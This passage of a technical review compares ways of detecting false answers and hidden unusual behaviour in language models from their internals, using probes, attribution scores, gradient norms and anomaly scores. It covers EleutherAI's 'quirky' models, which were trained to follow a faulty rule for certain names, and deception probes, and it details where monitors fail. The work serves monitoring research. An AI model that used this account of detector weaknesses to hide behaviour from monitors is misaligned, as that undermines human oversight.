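- Self-attention: the last layer's "self-attention scores". These are probably the output of the attention heads and not the attention weights, because the classifier needs an input of fixed length and the number of weights varies with the question.
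- MLP activations from the last layer.

Each signal had its own classifier, trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the other 20%. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models, then the lowest and highest values for any one model and question set.

| Signal | TriviaQA | Capitals | Founders | Birthplaces | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.34–0.68 |
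| Softmax | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.72 |
| Self-attention | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.61–0.81 |
| MLP activations | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.64–0.80 |

MLP activations have a slightly higher average than self-attention, and the highest overall, on every question set. Training on all four sets at once raised their best result to 0.82. Attribution is below 0.5 in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and question set.

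The researchers also tried SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers and measures how well they agree. Its AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.58. They sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the answers nearly identical, but when they checked one model at 1.0, the results were no better.

### Why attribution did so badly

About 96% of the answers began with a newline character. Integrated gradients divides the probability of a chosen output token among the input tokens, and here the chosen token was nearly always that newline. The scores therefore show which words in the question made the model start a new line, which it did whether or not its answer was correct.

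An activation at the same position isn't tied to the newline in this way, because the model has already processed the whole question and the vector can hold information about the answer to come. The good results for activations are more interesting for this reason, since the first token itself reveals almost nothing, but the comparison is also unfair to attribution. In preliminary experiments, Snyder and colleagues tried the last token and averages over the whole answer, and found no meaningful improvement. The example they give is averaging softmax probabilities, so it is unclear how thoroughly they tested attribution on the tokens that contain the answer.

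They also discarded the signs of the attributions. Integrated gradients gives each question token a vector with one entry per embedding dimension, and they used the vector's length as the token's score. Tokens with entries (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) therefore both score 0.42, although the first raises the output probability by 0.6 and the second leaves it unchanged.

The attribution scores also had a different classifier, a four-layer recurrent network that reads one score at a time, while the other signals went into a network with a single hidden layer. Expanding the recurrent network to 12 layers didn't help (0.46 against 0.48 for Falcon 40B on TriviaQA), but a different type of classifier might have. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the classifier on their Boolean task, the AUROC ranged from 0.617 with a random forest to 0.764 with logistic regression.

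Snyder and colleagues had expected the model to concentrate credit on a few words when it was right. In one example, Falcon 40B correctly answered a question about the resort town of Sliema with "Malta", and most of the credit went to "town" and "island". Credit was slightly more spread out for false answers than for correct ones on TriviaQA, but less spread out on the single-topic sets. Results from the translation studies also differed in direction, so a fixed rule that spread-out credit means a false answer would probably not work.

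### The values below 0.5

None of these problems explains an AUROC of 0.34. Scores with no information should give an AUROC of about 0.5, rarely more than 0.03 away from that on the 2,000 test questions about capitals. A value of 0.34 means that the scores contain information but rank the answers backwards.

This can happen with a hand-picked score when the researcher guesses the wrong direction. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which compares probes with measures of confidence, flips the sign of its confidence scores so that larger values should indicate errors. A trained classifier should not need this step, because it learns the direction from the labels.

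The accuracies that Snyder and colleagues report for the same classifiers make the low AUROCs harder to believe. The two lowest AUROCs both come from questions about capitals:

| Model | Accuracy of calling every answer false | Accuracy of the attribution classifier | AUROC of the attribution classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

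On OPT, the attribution classifier was barely more accurate than calling every answer false. It may have learned very little, and its ranking may reflect something irrelevant, such as the length of the question.

That explanation doesn't work for OpenLLaMA, where the classifier was 14 points more accurate than calling every answer false. To be 70% accurate with an AUROC of 0.35, it would have to score about a third of the correct answers below nearly all the false ones, and nearly all the other correct answers above them. This is possible but very odd. A mistake such as reversed labels in the AUROC calculation seems more likely, or the two figures may come from different training runs. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.35 into 0.65, which is what the softmax classifier scored on the same questions. But reversed labels can't explain all the results, because the same correction would turn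 attribution's best AUROC, 0.68 for OPT 30B on capitals, into 0.32.

These results are weak evidence that attribution scores contain no information about false answers, but the accuracies aren't strong evidence that the scores do contain it. On birthplaces, the attribution classifier for Falcon 40B was 89% accurate, but the model got 94% of birthplaces wrong, so calling every answer false would have been more accurate.

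### Attribution for every token

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the newline problem by computing attribution scores for every token of the answer. It looks for answers that are inconsistent with documents in the prompt.

The attribution method multiplies the residual-stream vector at each stage by the output matrix and applies the softmax. This gives the probability that the model would assign to the token it wrote if the computation stopped there. A component's contribution is the change in this probability from before the component to after it. In a one-layer model, for example, the probability might be 0.01 from the embedding alone, 0.05 after attention, 0.40 after the MLP and 0.70 after the final normalisation. The contributions are 0.01, 0.04, 0.35 and 0.30, which add up to the final probability of 0.70.

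Lu and colleagues further divide attention's contribution among the heads, then use the attention weights to divide each head's share among the question, the documents, the earlier part of the answer and the current token. The embedding, the MLPs and the final normalisation bring the total to seven sources. They group the scores by part of speech before training a classifier, because relying on the MLPs is normal when a model writes "the" but more suspicious when it writes a name. In one analysis of the trained detector, answers were more likely to be false when the documents contributed little to their nouns or the final normalisation contributed heavily to their numbers.

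Lu and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They also emphasise that the contributions add up exactly to the output probability. That doesn't show that the method credits the right components, because any list of successive changes adds up to the total change.

The division of credit among heads is particularly doubtful. Each head gets a share proportional to $e^{\Delta z}$, where $\Delta z$ is the amount it adds to the token's logit. If one head adds 2 and another subtracts 1, they get 95% and 5% of the credit, so the second head is credited with part of a rise that it reduced. The intermediate readings also leave out the final normalisation, and any error this causes ends up in the normalisation term. This makes heavy reliance on normalisation hard to interpret.

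### Documents from the training data

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a gradient norm with several signals from the forward pass. They wanted to tell whether a model uses a document in its prompt or repeats what it remembers from training. The text of the answer can't show this when both would produce the same words, so they tested whether the model's internals differ between documents that were in its training data and documents that were not.

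They took 250 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. Half came from copies of Wikipedia made before March 2017, which they counted as training data, and half from after February 2018, which they counted as unseen. Each model processed a request to continue the passage twice, once with the full passage in the prompt and once without. From these runs they computed four signals, each with one number per layer:

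- Displacement: the activation with the passage minus the activation without it, projected onto the direction in which these differences vary most. For layer $\ell$ this is $(h^c_\ell - h^0_\ell)\cdot v_\ell$.
- Logit lens: the difference between the next-token predictions that the output matrix gives for the layer's activations with and without the passage. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities.
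- Attention flow: the average attention that the last token pays to the passage.
- Gradient norm: the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activation.

Each signal therefore supplied between 32 and 48 features. The classifiers were trained on four fifths of the passages and tested on the remaining fifth, in five rotations. This comparison is more even than the one by Snyder and colleagues, where the signals had very different numbers of features and one used a different kind of classifier.

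| Model (AUROC) | Gradient norm | Attention flow | Logit lens | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.500 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.957 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.500 | 0.846 | 0.792 | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.500 | 0.825 | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.859 | 0.910 |

Displacement, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, has the best average but scores highest on only one model. Its lead depends on its score of 0.957 on Llama. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.781 for displacement on the same model and dataset, using features from 12 selected layers. The corresponding scores for Mistral and Qwen are 0.860 and 0.947. With these three scores, the average would fall to 0.863, about the same as for the logit lens.

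Yu and colleagues conclude from the 0.500 that the gradient norm carries no information about whether a passage was in the training data. A coding error seems more likely. With 250 passages, an uninformative signal would typically score about 0.04 above or below 0.5. Its chance of scoring 0.500 to three decimal places is about 1 in 100 for one model, and about 1 in a million for three independent models. A constant feature always scores exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half. The feature would be constant if, for example, the program had recorded every gradient as zero.

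There is also some reason to expect a working gradient norm to do slightly better than chance. Gradient norms tend to grow as the probability of the target falls, and the best scores based on the probability of the passage's text had AUROCs between 0.565 and 0.575 on these three models. The result is therefore very weak evidence about how well gradient norms work as detectors.

The paper also includes simpler probes. One used only the last layer's activation on the passage, with no second run for comparison, and had an AUROC of 0.732 on Mistral, 0.775 on Qwen and 0.832 on Llama. Probes on the full difference between the two runs reached 0.90 to 0.99, but used only 50 passages. Each test portion has about five passages of each kind, which gives about 25 pairs for calculating the AUROC, so these figures are very rough.

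Replacing the displacement direction with a difference of means raised the AUROC to between 0.969 and 0.981. These figures are probably too high, because Yu and colleagues used the labels of 100 passages to find the direction and then included those passages in the evaluation. With thousands of dimensions and only 100 examples, a difference of means can separate those examples very well by chance.

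A larger problem is that the labels don't record whether the model answered from memory or from the passage in the prompt. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a passage's presence in the training data only makes it possible for the model to answer from memory. The labels are also uncertain, because all three models came out in 2024 and their training data probably included many Wikipedia passages from after February 2018. The classifiers may partly be distinguishing older text from newer text, although matching the two groups by topic changed the AUROC by less than 0.06. We can't infer from good performance on this task how well the same signals would detect false answers or deception.

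In this study, as in those by Zhao and colleagues and Kamat and colleagues, the researchers' own signal performed best. Snyder and colleagues, who were not promoting any one signal, found that activations performed best, but their attribution results are too doubtful for a fair ranking.

### What each signal costs

The signals differ much more clearly in the computation they need than in their accuracy. A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations. A forward pass through a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion per token, so the probe adds less than a millionth of that.

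Computing a gradient norm requires a backward pass. This seems to take about as long as a forward pass, since the gradient method used by Kamat and colleagues roughly doubled the time per question.

Snyder and colleagues note that all their signals except attribution need no computation beyond the forward pass. They approximated integrated gradients with 50 points between an all-zero baseline and the question. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass, so explaining one output token takes the equivalent of about 100 forward passes. Their models wrote answers of up to 100 tokens, so scoring each token separately would take up to 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes per answer, which may be why they computed attributions for only the first token.

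| Signal | Extra computation |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe | One dot product |
| Displacement | One forward pass without the document |
| Gradient norm | One backward pass |
| TPA | No backward pass, but a reading of the token's probability after every component |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 forward and 50 backward passes for each output token |
| Attribution graph (Zhao and colleagues) | Up to about 4,100 backward passes for each reasoning step |

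TPA needs no backward pass, but in Llama 3 8B its probability readings take roughly four times as much computation as the forward pass. Each reading uses the whole output matrix, which has about 525 million weights, and TPA makes 65 readings, one for the embedding and two for each of the 32 layers.

These figures don't account for how many labelled examples each signal needs. A gradient norm needs fewer than a probe because it can work with a simple threshold, but Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on it too, and their comparison does not reflect this advantage.

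An operator could reduce the average compute by running integrated gradients only on answers that a faster detector flags, as Keenan and colleagues suggest for their own slow method. If a probe flagged 2% of answers, running integrated gradients for one token of each flagged answer would add the equivalent of two forward passes per answer, averaged over all answers. This would be worth doing only if attribution corrected some of the probe's mistakes, but in experiments by Snyder and colleagues, a classifier that received all four signals did no better than classifiers trained on one.

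## The signals compared at spotting unusual behaviour without labels

Researchers can label false answers by looking up the facts. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case where that doesn't work. A model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras, and the picture is the same either way. ARC wants to tell these two cases apart.

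EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, used the quirky models to compare activations, attribution scores and gradient norms on a much simpler version of this problem. It published two blog reports, and in April 2025 Johnston and colleagues published a paper on the same experiments. Some averages differ between the first blog report and the paper.

### The questions and the faulty rules

The quirky models come from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote twelve sets of two-choice questions, each with a faulty rule for the model to follow when the prompt names Bob. These are six of the twelve:

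| Question set | What the model judges | Bob's rule | Harder questions have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Whether a sum is right | Add one to the first digit of the true sum | Larger numbers |
| Hemisphere | Whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere | Yes if its longitude is above 0 | Smaller cities |
| Population | Whether a city has over 30,000 people | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | Smaller cities |
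| Natural language inference | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Look for a negation word such as "not" | Answers that other language models find hard to predict |
| Sentiment | Whether a review is positive | Look for any of 2,000 positive words | The same |
| SciQ | Whether an answer to a science question is right | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying passage | The same |

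Four of the others also involve arithmetic (subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring). EleutherAI excluded the last two, on capital cities and authors, from its analysis because the model began to overfit before it learned to answer differently for Bob.

Mallen and colleagues fitted an anomaly detector to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested whether it could distinguish the hardest quarter of Bob's questions from the hardest quarter of Alice's. They trained a probe on every layer to predict Alice's answers and used the probes' outputs as the detector's input. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.95. But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could score this well using the name alone.

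EleutherAI therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples, the only ones known to be normal, were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test examples were hard questions with the other twelve names of each kind. On Mistral 7B, with activations as the signal, the new names improved detection only on modular addition. On the other question sets, detection stayed the same or got worse, often much worse. The earlier scores evidently depended partly on the name.

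This control removes only the literal name. The researchers trained each model on all 32 names, so the model had to learn which group each name belongs to in order to answer as intended. A detector that detects the group can still separate Alice from Bob, whatever rule the model then follows.

### The features

Each detector consists of a set of features and a score for how unusual they are. The simplest features are residual-stream activations.

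The *attribution* features use attribution patching to estimate what would happen if each attention head produced its average output. Let $F$ be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", $a_k$ the output of head $k$ and $\bar a_k$ its average. The estimated effect of the head is

$$e_k = (\bar a_k - a_k)^\top g_k, \qquad g_k = \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}.$$

This gives 32 numbers for a layer with 32 heads. A more detailed version moves each head's output to its average along one direction at a time, using ten main directions of variation.

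The *gradient norm* features keep only the length of each gradient, $\|g_k\|$. The effect above can also be written as

$$e_k = \|\bar a_k - a_k\| \cdot \|g_k\| \cdot \cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the change and the gradient. A gradient norm therefore contains one of the three factors. If a head produces exactly its average output, its effect is 0, but its gradient norm can still be large. The norm measures how much the answer depends on a head and leaves out whether the head is doing anything unusual.

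The *probe shift* features use a probe that predicts the model's own yes-or-no answer from an intermediate layer. Attribution patching estimates how changes to heads in earlier layers would alter the probe's output. Johnston and colleagues describe the feature as the loss of accuracy that such changes would cause, while the first blog report subtracts the estimated effect on the probe from the effect on the model's final output. In both versions, the probe is trained only on trusted examples and is never trained to recognise Bob.

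### The anomaly scores

The *Mahalanobis distance* of a feature vector $x$ is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the trusted examples and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A point 5 units from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 5, but one 5 units away along the second has a distance of 0.5. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for this scaling, which is that misbehaviour shows up most clearly in directions where normal processing varies little. In practice, $\Sigma$ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which uses the distance as a baseline, adds a multiple of the identity matrix to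 $\Sigma$ before inverting it.

The *local outlier factor* compares how crowded the trusted data are around a point and around its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)}.$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest trusted examples, and $\rho$ is the density around a point, roughly one divided by the average distance to its own nearest neighbours. If a test example is 6 units from its neighbours, and they are 2 units from theirs, the local outlier factor is about 3. A normal point scores about 1. The factor is useful when normal data form several clusters, such as one for "Yes" and one for "No". The Mahalanobis distance is lowest, meaning most normal, in the empty space between two clusters, but the local outlier factor is high there.

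*Quantum entropy* also uses the test examples, without labels. It first rescales every example so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in all directions. If the test data then vary by more than 1 in some direction, that direction may separate normal examples from anomalous ones. Up to constants, the score is

$$q(x) = \tilde x^\top e^{\alpha \tilde\Sigma}\, \tilde x,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the rescaled example, measured from the trusted mean, and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the rescaled test data. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the squared Mahalanobis distance. As $\alpha$ grows, the direction with the most excess variance dominates. For example, if the test data have a variance of 5 in one direction and 1 in another, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives the first direction $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of the second.

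The rescaling has to use the trusted data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out that rescaling mixed data by their own covariance makes all directions equivalent, so a search for the main direction picks one at random.

### Results on Mistral 7B

The table gives averages over the question sets, with scores combined across layers where the team did so. The quantum entropy figures are from the first blog report, and the local outlier factor figures are from the paper. The blog's local outlier factor figures differ by at most 0.001. The Mahalanobis column gives the figures from both sources because they disagree.

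| Features | Quantum entropy (uses test data) | Local outlier factor | Mahalanobis distance (blog / paper) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | 0.936 | 0.846 | 0.871 / 0.816 |
| Probe shift | 0.864 | 0.852 | 0.848 / 0.846 |
| Attribution | 0.840 | 0.850 | 0.805 / 0.827 |
| Gradient norm | 0.688 | – | – |

Activations clearly perform best with test data, but the three kinds of features that the team scored without it are nearly tied, and their order depends on the score and the report used.

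The tie also makes probe shift look better against activations than it is. The activation averages cover nine question sets and the others cover ten, because there is no activation result for squaring, one of the easiest sets. On the nine shared sets, the local outlier factor averages 0.846 for activations, 0.838 for probe shift and 0.837 for attribution. In the quantum entropy column, leaving out squaring lowers probe shift to 0.849, attribution to 0.831 and the gradient norm to 0.680, so activations lead by more.

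The attribution figure of 0.840 is for the more detailed version, which uses ten directions per head. The version that uses only each head's average scored 0.791. Activations had only one version in this column, which makes their lead a little more convincing.

Access to the test data probably helps so much because all the anomalies are of one kind. Bob follows a single rule in each question set and appears throughout the test data, so his examples can create a clear direction of excess variance. An operator looking for a rare behaviour, or for several different ones, would have a weaker signal. The reports are inconsistent about which extra data the detector had. The first blog report and the paper describe it as the unlabelled test set, but EleutherAI's second blog report describes it as easy examples of both kinds.

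The gradient norm ranks last overall, but it beat activations on natural language inference, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.814. Its lowest AUROC was 0.341, on SciQ. These results are better evidence about gradient norms than the 0.500 that Yu and colleagues reported, but they apply only to the gradient of a yes-or-no answer with respect to attention heads, not to the loss gradients that most gradient detectors use.

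The detectors responded to more than wrong answers, since they also did better than chance on questions where Bob's rule happens to give the right answer. On those questions, activations with quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.886 for probe shift, 0.837 for attribution and 0.713 for the gradient norm.

But the activations may have reflected only which group of names was used. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition as a task on which Mistral failed to learn quirky behaviour. If Mistral answered similarly for both groups, a detector of faulty reasoning should have found little difference between them. Yet activations separated the groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 using the local outlier factor. The features tied to the model's answer separated them less well. With quantum entropy, attribution scored 0.639 and the gradient norm 0.501, which is arguably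 the more correct result. Attribution still detected some difference between the groups, since it scored 0.885 with the local outlier factor.

Activation detectors did well on arithmetic in general. On ordinary addition, the local outlier factor reached 0.999 despite the new names and harder questions. Keenan and colleagues got a perfect score with their influence-function method on an easier version of this task, so their result doesn't show that the method beats a simple activation detector.

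EleutherAI also trained a plain supervised probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, which requires labels, but not labels of Bob's behaviour. The probe averaged 0.642. It did well on Population (0.912) and Hemisphere (0.842), where Bob's mistakes resemble misconceptions about the world, but did worse than guessing on addition (0.408).

### Where attribution did better

On natural language inference, attribution did better than activations, the reverse of the overall ranking. According to the first blog report, activations scored 0.568 with Mahalanobis distance, while attribution scored 0.908 with the same distance and 0.925 with the local outlier factor. Using the test data raised activations to 0.814 and attribution to 0.960.

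This may be because the two sentences in each question vary so much between examples that their content hides any trace of Bob in the activations. Attribution leaves out whatever has no effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No", so it would remove much of this variation. Bob's rule also depends on a single negation word, and attention heads that detect this word might have unusual effects.

The sentiment results count against a general rule of this kind. Reviews also vary widely in content, yet attribution scored 0.404 with Mahalanobis distance and activations scored 0.687. On reviews where Alice and Bob disagree, attribution fell to 0.240, so Bob's hard examples usually looked more like Alice's easy ones than Alice's own hard examples did. This might happen because looking for a positive word, as Bob does, takes no more work when a review is subtle or sarcastic, so the model's processing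 may stay close to what it does on easy reviews. Without labels, there is no way to know that the anomaly detector's scores should be reversed.

Attribution seems to carry some information that activations lack. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across question sets and layers, and found that the AUROCs of the two main activation detectors correlated at 0.97, while those of activations with Mahalanobis distance and attribution with the local outlier factor correlated at only 0.60. In several cases where activations did no better than chance, attribution did modestly better, and the opposite was much less common.

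The attribution features may also have missed an important part of the model. In a separate test, EleutherAI replaced activations from each Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical prompt naming Bob, and estimated the effect of every connection between components. On several question sets, a connection between the MLPs in the last two layers appeared to play a large role in switching between the two ways of answering. The attribution features cover only attention heads, so they can't isolate this connection. The test can't serve as an anomaly detector because it requires prompts naming Bob.

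### Two question sets with lopsided answers

In SciQ, over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false. In Population, all of Alice's easy statements were true and none of her hard ones were. This is because Mallen and colleagues defined difficulty by city size, so the easiest quarter contains the largest cities, which all have more than 30,000 people, and the hardest quarter contains the smallest. They left Population out of their anomaly detection results for this reason. EleutherAI kept both sets to find out how detectors perform when the share of true statements differs between easy and hard questions, though it had not intended the difference to be so extreme.

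The lopsided labels can make Bob look more normal than Alice, because nearly all the trusted examples are "true" answers. When the two disagree about a hard SciQ question, the correct answer is nearly always "false", so Alice answers "false" and Bob answers "true". One version of probe shift had an AUROC of 0.079 on questions where they disagree and 0.587 on questions where they agree. Probe shift is especially vulnerable because it depends on the model's answer, but activations also did poorly on SciQ, with an AUROC of 0.595 using Mahalanobis distance.

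On Population, the same activation detector reached 1.000. In EleutherAI's plots of layer 16, Alice and Bob separate along the direction in which the activations vary most, and easy and hard questions separate along the next one. This may explain the result, since a change in difficulty harms detection less if it moves activations in a different direction from the anomaly.

Harder questions can still make a detector's threshold unusable. AUROC compares hard Alice examples with hard Bob examples, so raising both sets of scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged. But if an operator set the threshold on easy questions, the detector might then flag every hard one. Mallen and colleagues mention this problem, and the averages above don't account for it.

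### Llama 3.1 8B

EleutherAI developed its methods on Mistral and held out Llama 3.1 8B to check them. The table, based on the paper, shows the mean and highest AUROCs across the detectors that don't use test data.

| Question set | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic (five sets) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
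| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Natural language inference | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Arithmetic remained easy, but most detectors were close to chance on everything else. Quantum entropy was again the best method, but its average was 0.791, compared with 0.936 on Mistral, and it also did poorly outside arithmetic.

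Part of the drop comes from datasets on which Llama had not learned the quirky behaviour. Johnston and colleagues measured how *quirky* each model was by comparing its loss on Alice's and Bob's answers after prompts naming each of them. A value of 0 or less means that the model has not learned to prefer each character's own answers. Llama fell below 0 on natural language inference, SciQ and Hemisphere, so a detector of faulty reasoning had little or nothing to find in those sets. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded cases without quirky behaviour, but their Llama averages include these three. Without them, the average for activations with the local outlier factor rises from 0.762 to 0.843.

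Population and Sentiment are therefore the more informative failures. Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on both, but activations with the local outlier factor scored only 0.581 and 0.488. The best result on Sentiment, 0.741, came from probe shift, which had scored 0.409 on Mistral with the same data and scoring rule. Reversals like this between two models of similar size would make it hard to choose a signal in advance.

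The team also tried transforming Llama's activations before scoring them, using either a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, or a *normalising flow*, a network that maps activations to a simpler distribution. The best version of each averaged 0.737, about the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations (0.741).

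### How far apart the two classes lie

The researchers found a better predictor of success than quirkiness. For each layer, they measured the *class separation*

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, divided by the total variance of all the test activations. No activation detector with Mahalanobis distance did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the notable exception, perhaps because of its lopsided labels. Llama's activations had less separation than Mistral's.

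A simplified calculation gives a similar range. It assumes that an activation has 4,096 independent entries, each with a variance of 1, and that Alice's test examples are distributed like the trusted ones. At $S = 0.01$, the averages for Alice and Bob are about 6.4 standard deviations apart, so a supervised probe along the line between them would separate the two almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance instead adds up deviations over all 4,096 entries, and for Alice the squared distance averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. Bob's shift adds only 41 to this average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. At $S = 0.1$, the shift adds about 410, and the AUROC is above 0.99.

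Real activations are strongly correlated, so the match with the observed range may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how an anomaly detector can fail on activations that a probe trained on labels would classify easily. It also suggests why unlabelled test data helped on Mistral, since such data can reveal the direction in which Alice and Bob differ.

Class separation is less useful for deciding whether to trust a detector on a new task, because computing it requires labelled examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs. The separation between Alice's and Bob's logits explained 9% of the variation in class separation. The total variance of the logits, which an operator could measure without labels, explained 21%.

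In its second blog report, EleutherAI called the results discouraging and lowered the priority of its anomaly detection work. Its main reason was that Llama had clearly learned unwanted behaviour that the detectors could not reliably find. Low quirkiness explained only some of the failures. The team said it might return to the problem if it found a substantially new approach. Johnston and colleagues add that detection was worse on the more capable of the two models. Two models are too few to establish a general trend, and they suggest testing whether there is one.

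## Which layer to read

A 32-layer model has at least 32 places to compute any of these signals. Disagreement about the best layer arises partly because a probe, a gradient and an attribution score at layer 20 respond to different parts of the computation.

### What reaches each layer

The residual stream after layer 20 is the token's embedding plus everything that the first 20 layers have written at that position. If layer 8 writes something that distinguishes false answers from true ones, a probe at layer 20 may still detect it. The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor guide to where the model computed the information.

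A probe can do worse at a later layer, because the layers in between add unrelated variation. Suppose that after layer 8 false answers lie 3 units from true ones along some direction, with a standard deviation of 1. A probe on that direction has an AUROC of 0.98. If each of the next twelve layers adds unrelated variation with a variance of 0.25 along that direction, the standard deviation at layer 20 is 2, and the AUROC falls to 0.86. A later layer can also cancel the information by adding a component in the opposite direction.

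Gradients depend on the layers above. With the vectors at all positions stacked into one, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{h_\ell}\mathcal{L} = (I + J_{\ell+1})^\top (I + J_{\ell+2})^\top \cdots (I + J_L)^\top\, \nabla_{h_L}\mathcal{L},$$

where $J_k$ is the derivative of what layer $k$ adds with respect to its input, and $L$ is the number of layers. At layer 8 of 32, the gradient has passed through 24 layers. If each of them lengthens it by 5% more for one prompt than for another, the two norms end up differing by a factor of $1.05^{24}$, or about 3.2. An early gradient norm can therefore vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. The gradient of a weight matrix also depends on the layers below, through the activation entering the matrix.

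Component attribution assigns a change to the layer where it occurs. If a head in layer 8 starts the behaviour, that head gets a high score, and heads in layer 20 get one only if they respond to what layer 8 wrote. Attribution scores from layer 20 could therefore miss something that a probe on the same layer detects. In probe shift, by contrast, the features for a probe at one layer cover the heads in all earlier layers, so they accumulate with depth much as the residual stream does.

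### How much the choice matters

EleutherAI's results for Mistral 7B on telling Alice's questions from Bob's fit this account fairly well. The table below compares the average AUROC over all layers with the AUROC at the best layer. Both columns are averages over the question sets.

| Features | Average over layers | Best layer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 0.613 | 0.747 (layer 31) | 0.134 |
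| Activations | 0.672 | 0.798 (layer 13) | 0.126 |
| Probe shift | 0.796 | 0.859 (layer 28) | 0.063 |
| Attribution, ten directions per head | 0.744 | 0.805 (layer 28) | 0.061 |

The activation row uses a different anomaly score, the isolation forest, because the tables give no single best layer for activations with Mahalanobis distance. It also covers nine question sets instead of ten.

Of the three detectors, the gradient norm is the most sensitive to the choice of layer. On addition it averages 0.509 over all layers, which is no better than guessing, but reaches 0.939 at layer 31, the last one. On subtraction it rises from 0.543 to 0.947. Only one MLP and the final normalisation come between the attention heads in layer 31 and the output, so the gradient there contains little unrelated variation. That MLP may also matter, since the connection into it seemed important for switching between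 Alice's and Bob's answers on several question sets, but this is only a guess for addition. Layer 31 isn't a safe choice in general, because the gradient norm did worse there than its average over all layers on modular addition (0.552 against 0.580) and SciQ (0.368 against 0.446).

The small difference for attribution is more surprising, because a layer's attribution scores cover only its own heads. Perhaps an unusual output in an early layer makes many later heads behave unusually too.

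The evidence favours late layers for detecting false answers. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from different layers of Falcon 40B, using general-knowledge questions. Classifiers on early layers did only slightly better than chance. Performance improved with depth, but the gains shrank. This may be partly because the classifiers read the last token of the question, which is often just a question mark, and attention needs some layers to bring information about the rest of the question to that position. A probe that reads the words of the answer might not need such a late layer.

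Bajwa and Poesio probed Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, at layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for high-stakes requests. They suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. For instance, the probe reads a median of six tokens in a deception example and 58 in a high-stakes one. But the deception probe's AUROC on the training data was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and their rule picks the earliest layer with the highest score. Layer 20 would have scored almost as well as layer 12 for deception, so the order of the three behaviours is weak evidence for their explanation.

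Layer numbers don't transfer well between models, even when expressed as a share of depth. To detect deception, the Apollo probe used layer 22 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama (28%), while Bajwa and Poesio used a layer at 38%. To detect high-stakes requests, the original study used layer 31 of 80 (39%), while Bajwa and Poesio used layer 20 of 32 (63%).

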